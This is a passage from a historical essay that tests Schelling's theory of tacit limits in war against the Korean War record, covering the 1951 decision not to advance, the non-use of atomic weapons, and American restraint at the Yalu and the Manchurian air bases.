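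Foot also observed that leaders in Washington came to see during the war that the Soviet Union was giving China much less support than the 1950 Sino-Soviet treaty had suggested. A reviewer in *The Journal of American History* found this observation especially provocative. If American restraint rested mainly on fear of Soviet entry, the discovery should have weakened that restraint.

### The missed opportunity of 1951

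In 2010 the political scientist Colin Jackson argued that American leaders had exaggerated the danger of escalation in the spring of 1951, and that their caution made them miss a chance to end the war on better terms. His argument concerns the limit on how far north UN forces would go within Korea.

China's second offensive that spring collapsed in late May. To take advantage, General James Van Fleet, who had succeeded Ridgway as commander of the Eighth Army, proposed on 28 May to land troops on the east coast behind the Chinese front. Jackson asked whether such a landing could have carried the UN forces to the narrow neck of the peninsula, well north of where they stood. Ridgway wrote down his objections on 31 May, and the landing did not take place.

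Jackson concluded that the advance was feasible. Several senior officers had largely shared Van Fleet's view at the time, including Admiral Forrest Sherman, the chief of naval operations, and Vice Admiral Turner Joy, who soon became the chief UN negotiator. Jackson also used Chinese generals' recollections and messages between Mao and Stalin. In one letter that June, Mao wrote that the Chinese and North Korean armies would have to stay on the defensive for the next two months.

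Jackson relied partly on the minutes of one meeting for evidence about the risk of escalation. At that meeting, Sherman favoured advancing as far as Wonsan, and two other officials stressed the danger of going north of that line. Jackson inferred that those two did not object to going that far, but he acknowledged that the minutes were loose and did not record this. He also noted that military opinion changed often. In January 1951 the Joint Chiefs largely adopted MacArthur's proposals for widening the war, but they soon moved away from them.

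Jackson thought that the political uproar over MacArthur's dismissal influenced the decision more than military calculation did. An administration that had just removed a general for wanting a bigger war would presumably have found it hard to start a major offensive a few weeks later. He argued that the decision made the war longer and more costly, and led later American leaders to worry too much about escalation and too little about easing off too soon. He added that an armistice line north of Pyongyang would have kept Seoul out of range of most North Korean artillery.

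The best reply is that Ridgway had to decide without seeing Mao's letters. According to Gibby, he thought that trying to destroy the Communist armies would be too hard, too costly and too unpredictable with the forces he had. It was also reasonable to estimate the risk as high after the previous autumn's advance had failed, even if Soviet and Chinese records later made that estimate look too high.

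This reply defends Ridgway's judgment better than it answers Jackson's point about domestic politics. Gibby disagrees about the politics and thinks MacArthur's removal gave Washington room to develop a strategy of limited war and negotiation. But he also counts the start of the truce talks as one of three chances the United States had to win, along with the weeks after Inchon and the settlement of the prisoner question.

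If Jackson is right, the Americans stopped for their own reasons, but those reasons were partly a misjudgment of the enemy and partly trouble at home. His case is also hard to explain with Schelling's theory of focal points. The neck of the peninsula was conspicuous on any map, and American officials were already discussing a limit at Wonsan, so the theory gives no clear reason why they should have stopped further south.

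### Lebow's objection

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow criticizes Schelling more generally. In *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), he argues that signals and reference points mean something only in context, which depends on the parties' history, culture and earlier dealings with each other. He thinks Schelling mistook the assumptions of microeconomics and of Cold War America for general truths about bargaining, and so misrepresented what happened in Cuba and Vietnam. Lebow recalls that his fellow political scientist Janice Gross Stein predicted, after hearing Schelling lecture in 1965, that bombing would fail to humble North Vietnam.

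His two cases come from after the Korean War, but Korea also provides an example. In 1950 China warned that it might intervene if American forces went north of the 38th parallel. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007) reports that many American officials either called the threat a bluff or doubted that China would act openly, and that many of them held that opinion until the Chinese were plainly in the war. Twomey (2011), in *The Military Lens*, connects such misperceptions to differences in military doctrine. Two armies with different ideas of how wars are won may draw opposite conclusions from the same deployment.

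A defender of Schelling can accept much of this. The theory requires only that each side can predict what the other will recognize, and shared history is one way to learn that, as it may have been for Schelling's New Haven players. A limit may also be easier to interpret than a threat. The Chinese could see that no bombs were falling beyond the Yalu as long as they kept watching, while the Americans had to judge what Mao would do in a situation that had not yet arisen before they could believe China's warning.

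If this defence is right and what people find obvious depends on their history and culture, however, an analyst cannot work out from a map which line two enemies will choose. Someone would have to find out what Chinese commanders expected, and Schelling's puzzles cannot show this because he tried them on Americans. Lebow's objection therefore counts more against Schelling's confidence in particular lines than against the idea that expectations can support a line.

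### Where the two views make different predictions

Both views are consistent with a war in which the bombers stopped at the Yalu. They differ on what else the record should contain.

| What to look for | If the limit was a convention | If each side had its own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The costs of crossing change, but the line does not | The limit survives moderate changes, and tends to break all at once | The limit loosens or tightens with the costs |
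| What leaders say in private | They mention what the enemy is sparing, and fear losing it | They talk about Europe, allies, shortages and the harm a wider war would do |
| Small violations | They cause alarm out of proportion to the damage | They matter about as much as the damage they do |

In the example with the raids, cheaper bombers turned a loss of 2 into a gain of 2. A government that considers only the gains and losses from the raids themselves should now cross the river. Another government might also believe that crossing has a 5 percent chance of destroying a limit, and that the collapse would mean a loss of 81, the figure from the earlier example with ten lines. Its expected loss is about 4, which exceeds the gain of 2, so it does not cross. A large enough gain would make either government cross, so only moderate changes can distinguish between the two views.

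Washington dropped its limits on bombing Rashin and the hydroelectric plants inside North Korea but kept the limit at the Yalu. That fits Schelling's argument, since an international border is much more conspicuous than an exempt port or power station in a country full of targets. It also fits the view that each side limited itself for its own reasons, because bombing China would have been more dangerous than bombing another North Korean target. The change that Foot describes is a better test. If Washington came to expect less Soviet help for China and still did not bomb it, fear of Soviet entry cannot be the whole explanation, unless the danger from Soviet and Chinese aircraft in Manchuria was growing at the same time.

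Private statements are useful evidence because governments have less reason to disguise their motives in them. Marshall and Bradley told senators in secret how much the UN forces gained from the enemy's restraint, which counts against the idea that Washington thought only of its own losses and risks. Similar remarks by Stalin or Mao would be stronger evidence of a convention, since a convention requires both sides. The absence of such remarks would be weaker evidence against one, because people can rely on a convention without mentioning it.

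Small violations also need careful interpretation, because a government may ignore a stray bomb either to preserve a limit or because it simply doesn't mind. The behaviour of the side that crossed the line is better evidence. If commanders punish their own pilots for a harmless flight over the river, they must think that the crossing itself matters. If they worry only when a raid hits something valuable, they are probably concerned about the damage.

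## Why atomic weapons were not used

More private statements survive about atomic weapons than about any other American limit. The State Department has published minutes of many meetings where American leaders discussed using the bomb in Korea. Those leaders had no settled rule against using it. They kept plans for atomic attacks, once sent complete bombs across the Pacific, and by May 1953 expected to need atomic weapons if the war grew.

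### The stockpile

According to Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs in June 1950 and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them. The government later declassified totals of 299 bombs for 1950 and 1,169 for 1953. Dingman also found a handwritten figure of 1,600 on a June 1953 Pentagon paper, which is well above the declassified total and may be a count of something else.

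American war plans in 1950 already assigned the country's atomic bombs to an offensive against the Soviet Union if a general war broke out. Planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, thought that even with the whole stockpile they would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission, because they lacked forward bases and fuel overseas. When the Korean War began, every aircraft equipped for atomic bombs was in the continental United States, and the armed forces held no complete bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept them all, and only the president could order it to hand them over.

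### From the first evening to Attlee's visit

On 25 June 1950, the war's first evening in Washington, Truman asked Vandenberg whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could, with atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war. Dingman notes that nobody in the room objected.

In July, Truman twice sent bombers abroad with everything needed for an atomic attack except the bombs' nuclear cores. The first group went to Britain and the second, of ten aircraft, to Guam. Truman had made a similar show of strength during the Berlin blockade, and Acheson probably leaked news of the second flight to the *New York Times*. It is not clear that anyone in Beijing understood the signal. The aircraft were back in the United States before Chinese troops began to cross the Yalu.

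On 30 November 1950, with the UN forces in retreat, Truman told reporters that the use of atomic weapons had always been under "active consideration" and that the commander in the field, then MacArthur, would be in charge of their use. The White House quickly clarified that by law only the president could authorize an atomic attack, but Attlee announced that he was flying to Washington anyway.

Papers written that week suggest that Truman was not as close to using the bomb as his remark made it sound. The Joint Chiefs recommended telling Attlee that the United States had "no intention" of using atomic weapons in Korea, except to protect an evacuation or prevent a "major military disaster". Collins flew to Tokyo, found MacArthur guardedly optimistic, and said publicly that he saw no need for atomic bombs. The communiqué expressed Truman's hope that the world situation would never call for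 the bomb and his wish to keep the prime minister informed, but Attlee did not get a veto.

State Department officials had already considered the question in November. They expected an atomic attack to split the UN coalition, reduce respect for the United States in Asia and perhaps bring war with China, for too little military gain. One of them, John Emmerson, predicted that people around the world would react very differently to atomic bombing than to conventional bombing, even if the military results were identical. His prediction did not depend on whether that reaction made sense.

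Acheson took the same view the following January, at a meeting of the National Security Council. Stuart Symington, who was in charge of wartime mobilization planning, called the bomb America's "political ace". Acheson replied that it was a "political liability", and that threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviets.

### Nine bombs in the Pacific

Truman came closest to preparing an atomic attack on 6 April 1951, five days before he dismissed MacArthur. He told Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that enemy aircraft were massed in Manchuria and Soviet submarines had gathered at Vladivostok. He said the Soviet Union might be about to strike the UN forces by air and cut them off from Japan by sea. He ordered Dean to transfer nine complete bombs to the Air Force, which sent them to Guam. Truman said he was not giving the Air Force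 permission to drop them.

According to Dingman, Truman's account was more alarming than the intelligence reports behind it, and Truman also had a domestic reason to send the bombs. He needed the reluctant Joint Chiefs to support MacArthur's dismissal. The deployment showed them that he took the danger of a wider war seriously. It also allowed Bradley to argue that Washington must be able to trust any commander who might handle atomic operations.

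Ridgway, the new commander, then received qualified authority to launch atomic strikes if the enemy made a major air attack from outside Korea. This was the closest American atomic policy came to reciprocity, because it made the atomic limit depend on the enemy's restraint in the air. In his broadcast of 11 April, Truman warned the Communist side that it would be responsible for what followed if it launched air attacks on the UN forces. He did not mention the bombs, however, and Dingman found no clear evidence that Chinese leaders knew about them. If this was tacit bargaining, the other side may not have known what the Americans were offering to hold back. The bombs were returned to the United States in late June.

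In September and October 1951, the Air Force rehearsed atomic attacks over Korea. According to the historian Bruce Cumings, lone B-29 bombers flew from Okinawa to North Korea and dropped dummy atomic bombs or large conventional ones. The exercise, called Hudson Harbor, was meant to test every step of an atomic strike, from assembling the weapon to aiming it. Its main lesson was that the Americans could rarely identify a large mass of enemy troops in time to hit it.

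An article in Smithsonian Magazine describes these threats, feints and practice runs as a second, nuclear Korean War that very nearly reached the battlefield. But Dingman thinks Washington never came close to using the bomb on the battlefield. The record up to the end of 1951 supports Dingman, since Truman's advisers repeatedly considered the bomb as a last resort, and the disaster they were reserving it for did not happen.

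### What Eisenhower's government discussed

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, with John Foster Dulles as his secretary of state. Both wanted to treat atomic weapons more like other weapons. At a National Security Council meeting on 11 February, Eisenhower suggested using them on the area around Kaesong, a neutral zone of about 28 square miles left over from the truce talks (National Security Council minutes, 1953). General Mark Clark, now commander of the UN forces, believed the enemy was filling it with troops. Bradley thought it unwise even to mention the idea to the allies yet. Dulles raised the moral problem and the Soviet success in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and said the United States should try to break down this "false distinction".

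The generals had more practical doubts. The Department of State's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* covers a meeting with the Joint Chiefs in late March. Collins said the Communist troops were dug in along 150 miles of front, and that tests the week before had shown that well-entrenched men could survive very close to an atomic explosion. The ports of Pusan and Inchon, however, were ideal targets for an enemy bomb. Paul Nitze, the State Department's chief planner, said there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using atomic weapons in Korea. He thought the decision depended on whether the advantages would outweigh the disadvantages.

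On 31 March, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that there were few good tactical targets, but that atomic weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory and a line across the narrow waist of Korea. He also worried about the effect on the allies, who expected to be the battleground in any atomic war with the Soviet Union. Still, according to the minutes, he and Dulles completely agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use the bomb given the state of world opinion at the time.

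Two days later, officials completed the National Security Council's *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953). It stated the rule then in force, which allowed atomic weapons only to avert a military disaster and only with the president's approval. The military disadvantages it listed included the drain on the stockpile and the damage to deterrence if the weapons failed to win a decisive victory. It also warned that using them would set a precedent, and that the UN side's ports, airfields and landing forces were better atomic targets than anything the enemy had.

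Eisenhower kept testing these objections. On 6 May he asked the National Security Council whether four North Korean airfields might be good places to try out an atomic bomb, which he now regarded as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". Bradley doubted it. A week later, according to the council's minutes, Eisenhower suggested that atomic bombs might be a cheaper way to destroy the enemy's dugouts than shells shipped from America. General John Hull, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, was not convinced. He said Korea had no good strategic targets, but that the military very much wanted atomic weapons for any operations outside it.

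The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that, if the truce talks failed and the government chose to settle the war by force, it should attack China by air and sea, advance to the waist of Korea, and use atomic bombs on a large scale. They advised against using only a few, which might fail or succeed only in part. On 20 May the National Security Council accepted this plan "as a general guide". Eisenhower's one major worry was that Soviet aircraft might attack Japan's almost undefended cities.

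Dingman does not consider this a decision to use the bomb, since nobody ordered the necessary preparations, which would have taken about a year. That seems right, but the plan still matters because, by the last spring of the war, the government's preferred way of fighting a larger war included atomic weapons.

### Why the wish to end the distinction is evidence for it

Dulles's complaint is good evidence that many people saw atomic bombs as different in kind from other bombs, since otherwise he would have had no distinction to break down. It is especially useful evidence because he disliked the distinction and would have been glad to find that nobody cared about it.

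The distinction between atomic and conventional weapons can restrain even someone who thinks it is foolish. Dulles believed the distinction was false, but he still concluded that the United States could not use the bomb for the time being because of how other people would react. Similarly, a driver who thinks everyone would be better off driving on the left still keeps to the right because other drivers do.

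But Dulles worried mostly about how allies and neutrals would react, while in Schelling's account the expectations of the two enemies matter most. Dulles blamed the Soviet Union for the distinction between atomic and other weapons, and he may have been thinking of campaigns like the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, a Soviet-backed petition to ban atomic weapons. On that view, Soviet propaganda had succeeded in establishing the distinction, and Moscow gave up very little for it because it had few bombs to hold back.

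The word "tabu" also does not prove that Eisenhower felt a moral prohibition. Everett Gleason, a Council official, drafted the minutes a week after the meeting, so the word may have been his. The distinction existed, but that does not show that it prevented an atomic attack.

### Convention, taboo or military cost

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives the best-known moral and political explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argues that a prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons developed gradually after 1945 and was only beginning to form during the Korean War. Some American leaders, including Truman, felt a personal horror of the bomb, but the taboo restrained officials mainly because they expected allies and the public to condemn the bomb's use. In her account, later leaders increasingly felt that using it was wrong in itself.

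If Truman held back because of a convention, he expected a first atomic attack to change what the enemy would do next. A taboo would have stopped him even if the enemy could not respond at all. Military reasons could also explain his restraint without either motive. The bomb was scarce and worked poorly against men in dugouts, and the generals had better uses for it.

| Explanation | What fits it | What fits it badly |
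|---|---|---|
| Convention | The warning about precedent and exposed UN ports; Ridgway's authority, which depended on enemy air attack | American leaders seldom spoke of the enemy as keeping an atomic limit in return |
| Taboo | Dulles's admission about world opinion; the State Department's advice of November 1950 | Nobody objected to Truman's first order for plans; the Council accepted an atomic plan in May 1953 |
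| Military cost | Collins on entrenched troops; Hull on targets; the fear that a failed attack would weaken deterrence | The stockpile nearly quadrupled, and the bomb still went unused |

The military drawbacks of using atomic bombs are probably enough to explain why none fell on Korea itself. In both 1950 and 1953, the generals had trouble naming a good target there. These drawbacks also offer an alternative to Schelling's explanation of why the limit was no bombs rather than a few. The Joint Chiefs saw a choice between none and many because a few bombs might achieve little and make the rest of the stockpile look less frightening. That reason did not depend on what the Chinese expected.

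The scarcity of bombs explains less as the war goes on. Thirty bombs would have been a tenth of the stockpile in 1950 but only about a fortieth in 1953. The Joint Chiefs' advice changed as bombs became more plentiful, as one would expect if scarcity was the main restraint. But the war ended before anyone had to act on that advice, so no one can know whether the limit would have held.

The taboo explanation best fits the fear of losing allies, which came up in nearly every discussion. It fits American public opinion much less well. According to Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, in November 1951 a majority of Americans supported using the bomb in Korea. Even the allies' objections might not have lasted. Walter Bedell Smith, Dulles's deputy, told the Council on 13 May that attacking China would probably break up NATO for a time, but that many friends would come back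 if the United States won quickly. Objections that a quick victory could overcome are more like a strong deterrent than a taboo.

Schelling's explanation has some direct support in these papers, but less than the others. Collins worried about Pusan because the Soviet Union might answer an American bomb with one of its own. That is a military argument, but it depends on how the enemy would respond. The warning about precedent also makes little sense unless American use would have made enemy use more likely. However, the American rule allowed the bomb in any military disaster, not only after the enemy had used atomic weapons. Schelling thought enemies would find such a vague exception hard to recognize, and the Chinese could not see it from the fact that no atomic bombs had been dropped.

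### Did nuclear threats end the war?

In January 1956, Dulles told *Life* magazine that he had sent China an "unmistakable warning" in 1953, and that it was a "pretty fair inference" that the threat had worked. *Thomas Schelling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) points out that Dulles also admitted the question would remain open until evidence about the enemy's decisions came out.

Dulles supposedly sent the warning through Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, whom he met in New Delhi on 21 and 22 May. Dingman examined the American records of those meetings. On the first day, Dulles said that if the truce talks failed, the United States would probably make a stronger military effort and might extend the area of the fighting. He added that only crazy people could think Americans wanted to prolong the war. When Nehru raised the danger again the next day, Dulles let the subject drop. According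 to the records, Dulles did not mention atomic weapons in either conversation.

The timing also counts against his claim. Stalin died in early March, and on 30 March China accepted, with qualifications, that prisoners need not go home against their will. The dispute over prisoners had therefore begun to ease nearly two months before Dulles met Nehru. Eisenhower suggested in April that he might let foreign intelligence services detect signs of atomic weapons being transferred to the military, but Dingman found no evidence that anyone carried out the idea. Rosemary Foot, writing in the same issue of *International Security* as Dingman, likewise doubted that nuclear threats had decided the matter.

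Fear of the bomb may still have helped bring about the armistice. The Communist negotiators accepted parts of the final American proposal in early June, shortly after Dulles's trip. Some historians have suggested that Eisenhower did not need to threaten the Chinese, because they already knew that he had the bomb and might use it. Ellis writes that when Mao entered the war in 1950, he said openly that not even American nuclear weapons could deter him. But that was an earlier decision, and a frightened leader might have said the same thing.

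If the Chinese gave way because they feared an atomic attack, they cannot have been confident that the Americans would keep to their limit. Dulles's claim is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that both sides had come to rely on a firm convention against atomic weapons. But the evidence against his claim does not prove that such a convention existed, since the Chinese may have had other reasons to settle.

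### How Korea became a precedent

American leaders did not mean to set a precedent against using the bomb. In October 1953, three months after the armistice, the United States adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons in a war as just as available for use as other munitions. On 3 December the National Security Council discussed what to do if China broke the truce. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a massive atomic air strike. Dulles thought Radford's plan would lead to a general war, but his own alternative began with a full atomic strike in Korea.

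A few days later, at a conference in Bermuda, the British and French resisted using atomic weapons automatically, even if the Communists attacked again. According to the National Security Council minutes for 10 December, Winston Churchill, again prime minister, expected "world-wide revulsion" if the United States used them first. He also feared that the Soviet Union would retaliate against British cities. Yet in his last talk with Eisenhower, he seemed to care more about preventing an announcement of such plans than about the plans themselves.

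Korea became a precedent anyway, because others could see what the United States had done but not what it had planned. In the extracts on Isegoria, Schelling also credits the war with confirming that the president actually controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons. This had not been obvious in November 1950, when Truman himself misstated it at a press conference. After Korea, anyone who wanted to use the bomb in a smaller crisis would have had to explain why it was needed there, when the United States had fought China for almost three years without it.

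The United States did not use atomic weapons in Indochina in 1954 or in the crisis over Taiwan that began the same year, although Dulles later boasted of nuclear threats in both. In a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1980, Schelling was thankful that no one had used an atomic weapon since Nagasaki. This record alone does not show how strong the inhibition was, because governments also had other reasons for restraint in each crisis. In a 2009 book, the political scientist T. V. Paul argues that non-use is a tradition, which is less binding than a taboo, and that governments have kept to it largely out of concern for their reputations.

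Later experiments give more reason to doubt that the American public has a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, a majority approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to avoid an invasion that would kill many American soldiers. These answers fit Bedell Smith's prediction that people would judge an atomic attack largely by whether it worked.

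The people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons may be more cautious than the public. Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against enemies that had none, which was the situation the United States faced with China in Korea. A war game has no real casualties, so it cannot show what the same people would do if their army were close to defeat. But unlike survey respondents, the players had to think about what their opponents would do next.

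## The Yalu River and the bases in Manchuria

American pilots flew up to the Yalu almost every day for two and a half years. Some breached the limit by crossing the river, and the governments on both sides had to decide how much that mattered. The war provides no similar evidence of how the enemy would have answered a small breach of the limit on atomic weapons, because no one used one in Korea.

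### The fighters across the river

On 1 November 1950, Russian pilots flying swept-wing MiG-15 jets made a surprise attack on UN aircraft near the Yalu. The US Air Force's official history still suggested in 1983 that the pilots were Chinese, according to a Washington Times review (2003) of Xiaoming Zhang's book *Red Wings over the Yalu*. Air & Space Forces Magazine rates the MiG above the American F-80 and F-84, and says it had a few advantages even over the newer F-86 Sabre, especially at high altitude.

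The main MiG base was at Antung, directly across the river from the Korean town of Sinuiju. American pilots could see the fighters on the ground and watch them take off. A MiG pilot could climb over Manchuria, cross the river when he liked and go home when his fuel ran low. A Sabre pilot had to fly about 200 miles from the Seoul area and could stay only about twenty minutes. According to TIME's *Some Crazy War*, his orders forbade him to cross the border or even fire across it.

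The Yalu therefore restricted only one side. Chinese and Soviet aircraft constantly flew south over it, as Chinese armies had marched over it. The Communist side's limits lay much further south. The two sides may have been trading one limit for another, or each may have been holding back for its own reasons, and the locations of the limits are not enough to tell which.

### Half of each bridge

On 5 November 1950, with Chinese troops already in Korea, MacArthur ordered his air commander, General George Stratemeyer, to destroy the Korean ends of all the bridges from Manchuria. Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of the US Army's history, describes Washington's response the next day. Stratemeyer's message describing the order reached Washington about three and a half hours before his bombers were due to take off. Robert Lovett, the deputy secretary of defense, doubted that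 cutting the bridges was worth the danger of bombing Chinese territory. Dean Rusk, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States had promised to consult Britain before taking any action that might involve attacks on Manchuria. He also worried about what the Soviet Union would do if China invoked their treaty. Truman said he would approve the raid only if MacArthur's forces were in immediate and serious danger, and the Joint Chiefs stopped all bombing within five miles of the border.

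Two days after advising Washington against hasty conclusions, MacArthur protested that men and supplies "pouring across" the bridges threatened to destroy his command. Truman gave way, and about twelve hours after their first order the Joint Chiefs sent a second. The State Department's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Commander in Chief, Far East* (1950) records that MacArthur could bomb the "Korean end of Yalu bridges", but no dams or power plants, and had to take extreme care to keep out of Manchurian territory and airspace. The Joint Chiefs feared that the Chinese, and even the Soviets, would do more in response to what they "might well construe as an attack on Manchuria".

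A Yalu bridge was useless to the Chinese army whether its southern or northern spans were destroyed. Much of the reason for sparing the northern end must therefore have been how the Chinese would interpret a bomb on that bank. Bombs aimed at the northern end would also probably have killed people in Antung, and the promise to Britain would have ruled them out however China was likely to react.

The rule made the bridges very hard to hit. Emmett O'Donnell, who led the bombers, told the Senate in 1951 that his crews could not fly over "an inch" of Manchuria. Because of the bends in the Yalu, this left only one course to the main bridges at Antung, and Chinese gunners placed their batteries along it. MiGs flew beside the bombers on the Chinese side of the river, about two miles away. Shortly before the bombers were due to drop their bombs, the MiGs climbed, turned, attacked from the front and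 flew back into Manchuria.

Twelve bridges linked North Korea to Manchuria and the Soviet Union. Between 8 November and 5 December, American airmen cut four of them and damaged most of the others. By then the Yalu had frozen over in many places, and the enemy was building pontoon bridges. So Washington kept to the rule even when it put American forces at a military disadvantage and MacArthur was saying that his army's survival depended on the bridges. A convention should survive that kind of pressure, but Washington also acutely feared a war with the Soviet Union that month, and fear alone could have led it to give the same order.

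Washington also considered a different kind of line for the ground troops. A record in the Truman Library shows that on 21 November Collins, the Army chief of staff, traced a possible stopping line on a map. It began at a small river about ten miles east of the mouth of the Yalu and followed high ground ten to twenty-five miles back from the border. It might have been a good line to defend, but the Chinese could hardly have guessed where it ran, whereas they could see where the bombing stopped.

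### Two or three minutes of pursuit

Because MiG pilots often escaped over the river, American commanders asked for "hot pursuit", the right to follow an attacker home. In mid-November the State Department told several allied governments that it might have to let pilots chase enemy aircraft into Manchuria for two or three minutes, or twenty to thirty miles at the speed of a Sabre.

The French wanted to know whether Washington was consulting them or just informing them. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Johnson, 1950) records a visit on 16 November from a French diplomat named Millet, who said his government was very concerned, above all because the Americans seemed ready to decide without the UN. Johnson, an official in the State Department's office for Northeast Asia, assured him that any views the allies expressed would carry full weight. Millet telephoned the next day to say that the views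 he had expressed were now France's official views. Other allies also objected, and Washington dropped the idea.

American leaders were willing to cross the river in this case, but their allies stopped them. That fits the view that each side had its own reasons for restraint, since the United States wanted to keep the coalition together whatever China did. But the allies' objection depended partly on the enemy, because they feared that China or the Soviet Union would respond to a pursuit by escalating.

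Hot pursuit would also have been hard for the enemy to recognize as a rule. A Chinese radar operator who saw a Sabre cross the river could not have known that it would turn back after three minutes. A total ban is easier to recognize, but hard for pilots to obey. In a June 1952 debate printed in Hansard (1952), a member of the British Parliament said it was ridiculous to draw a line across a map and assume that nothing must happen beyond it, when even the older fighters in Korea covered five miles a minute. He was right about a pilot in the middle of a chase, but a bomber crew plans its route before take-off and has much less excuse for crossing the line.

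### The condition attached to the sanctuary

By the following February, sparing Manchuria looked less militarily damaging. MacArthur had said that he must bomb China to stay in Korea at all. According to Korean War Online's *The United Nations Strike Back*, he now argued only that he could not safely attempt major operations in North Korea without doing so. He passed on an urgent request from Stratemeyer to ease the restrictions along the Yalu, but a State Department record of the discussion shows that Bradley and the State Department preferred to leave them unchanged.

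The Joint Chiefs were more worried about what the aircraft in Manchuria might do to the UN forces. Nitze (1951), in *Memorandum of Conversation*, described a meeting on 6 April at which Bradley showed British representatives a chart of about 800 aircraft on some 90 airfields in North Korea, Manchuria and North China. Bradley also read out a proposed directive that would allow the American commander to strike those bases if the enemy launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

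Sir Oliver Franks, the British ambassador, said his ministers would want to make such a decision themselves and to warn the enemy before acting on it. Admiral Sherman asked whether they could give the warning before an attack, since there would be no time afterwards. Lord Tedder, who headed the British military mission, thought the important question was how much damage an attack did. He pointed out that air raids often look worse at first than they turn out to be.

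Truman approved the authority on 6 or 7 April, but the Joint Chiefs did not pass it on to MacArthur before his dismissal on 11 April. Ridgway received it before the end of the month. The Americans kept refusing British requests for time to consult. According to the State Department's *Memorandum on the Substance of Discussions at a Department of State–Joint Chiefs* (1951), Collins said on 18 April that the United States would have to react even if the allies said no. On 1 May, in a message reproduced by HKinTexts, Acheson told the British foreign secretary that consultation after an attack would take hours or even days, at a time of grave danger to the troops.

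The order made the limit reciprocal, since the Americans would leave the Manchurian bases alone for as long as the enemy did not use them for a major attack on the UN forces. It also shows that Washington did not count the existing MiG attacks from Manchuria as a breach that justified bombing Antung. The MiGs had been attacking for five months, but they were fighting for control of the air over North Korea.

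The word "major" set a limit of degree, which Schelling thought enemies would struggle to find, and the Chinese had not seen the order. But they did not need to know the exact threshold to stay well below it. They also had some warning from Truman's broadcast of 11 April.

On 9 May more than 300 American aircraft attacked the airfield at Sinuiju, on the Korean bank of the Yalu. UN Security Council (1951), which reprints the military communiqués, calls the raid the heaviest attack of the war. The Americans did not bomb the more dangerous airfield at Antung, a few miles away across the river, where MiGs were based.

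The condition became stricter over time. In *The Commander in Chief, Far East to the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Clark (1953) asked in February 1953 for authority to attack the Manchurian bases whenever he judged that enemy air operations threatened his forces. The Joint Chiefs agreed about the threat, but told him to report the facts and his recommendation to them first. Yet they had also considered lifting the limit whether or not the Chinese attacked from the air. The State Department's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Commander in Chief Far East* (1952) shows that in September 1952 they thought that, if the truce talks failed, it might become advisable to end every restriction except those on attacking the Soviet Union and on using atomic or chemical weapons.

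### The raid on Suiho

The Suiho dam stood on the Yalu, with its power station on the Korean bank. Ridgway had been free to attack North Korea's other hydroelectric plants since July 1951, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the raid, but Suiho was still off limits. On 18 June 1952 the Joint Chiefs asked State Department officials whether they objected to including it in a raid that General Clark was planning. The officials thought probably not, and by the next day Truman had agreed. The Joint Chiefs reminded Clark that he still had no authority to attack Manchuria. On 23 June UN aircraft bombed Suiho and four other plants, and returned over the next four days.

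The raid caused an uproar in London. On 25 June, a speaker in the Commons said that the plants served civilians in Korea, Manchuria and Siberia, and that the attack would hurt those civilians far more than the enemy's army (Hansard, 1952). He also noted that both parties in Britain had tried to keep the war inside Korea.

If the speaker was right about who used the electricity, the raid did more harm to China than a few bombs on the northern end of a bridge would have. But the bombs fell in Korea, and neither China nor the Soviet Union widened the war in response. This suggests that where the bombs landed mattered more than the damage they did to Chinese interests. Or perhaps, by the summer of 1952, neither government would have widened the war over anything short of an invasion.

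According to American accounts of the raid, many of the MiGs at Antung took off and flew inland instead of defending the dam. Their commanders may have thought the Americans were going to attack the airfields. If so, they did not fully trust the limit, even after the bombers had respected it for more than a year and a half.

### Accidents, apologies and deliberate crossings

American commanders kept their forces some distance from the border and changed that distance several times. In April 1951, according to Korean War Online's *New Direction, New Policy*, Ridgway told his officers that a rash act could lead to a world war and ordered them to test their control over their units frequently.

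| Date | Margin that American leaders ordered |
|---|---|
| 6 November 1950 | No bombing within 5 miles of Manchuria (in force for about twelve hours) |
| April 1951 | Within 3 miles of China or 20 miles of Soviet territory, air and naval action only in support of UN operations |
| June 1952 | No operations within 12 miles of Soviet territory |

The enemy could not have known these distances. The margins were meant to keep pilots from reaching the border by mistake, and the border itself did not change. A government that cared only about damage would have had little need for them, since a jet that strays over a river for a minute does hardly any damage.

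Pilots made mistakes anyway. In August 1950 China complained that American aircraft had strafed its territory. The United States replied that orders strictly forbade pilots to cross the frontier, that there was no evidence that any had, and that it would welcome a UN investigation on the spot (UN Security Council, 1950). A few days later it admitted that one aircraft might have strafed a Chinese airfield by mistake, and promised to discipline any flier responsible (Wanganui Chronicle, 1950). The Soviet delegate, Jacob Malik, said that such attacks "could develop into a general war".

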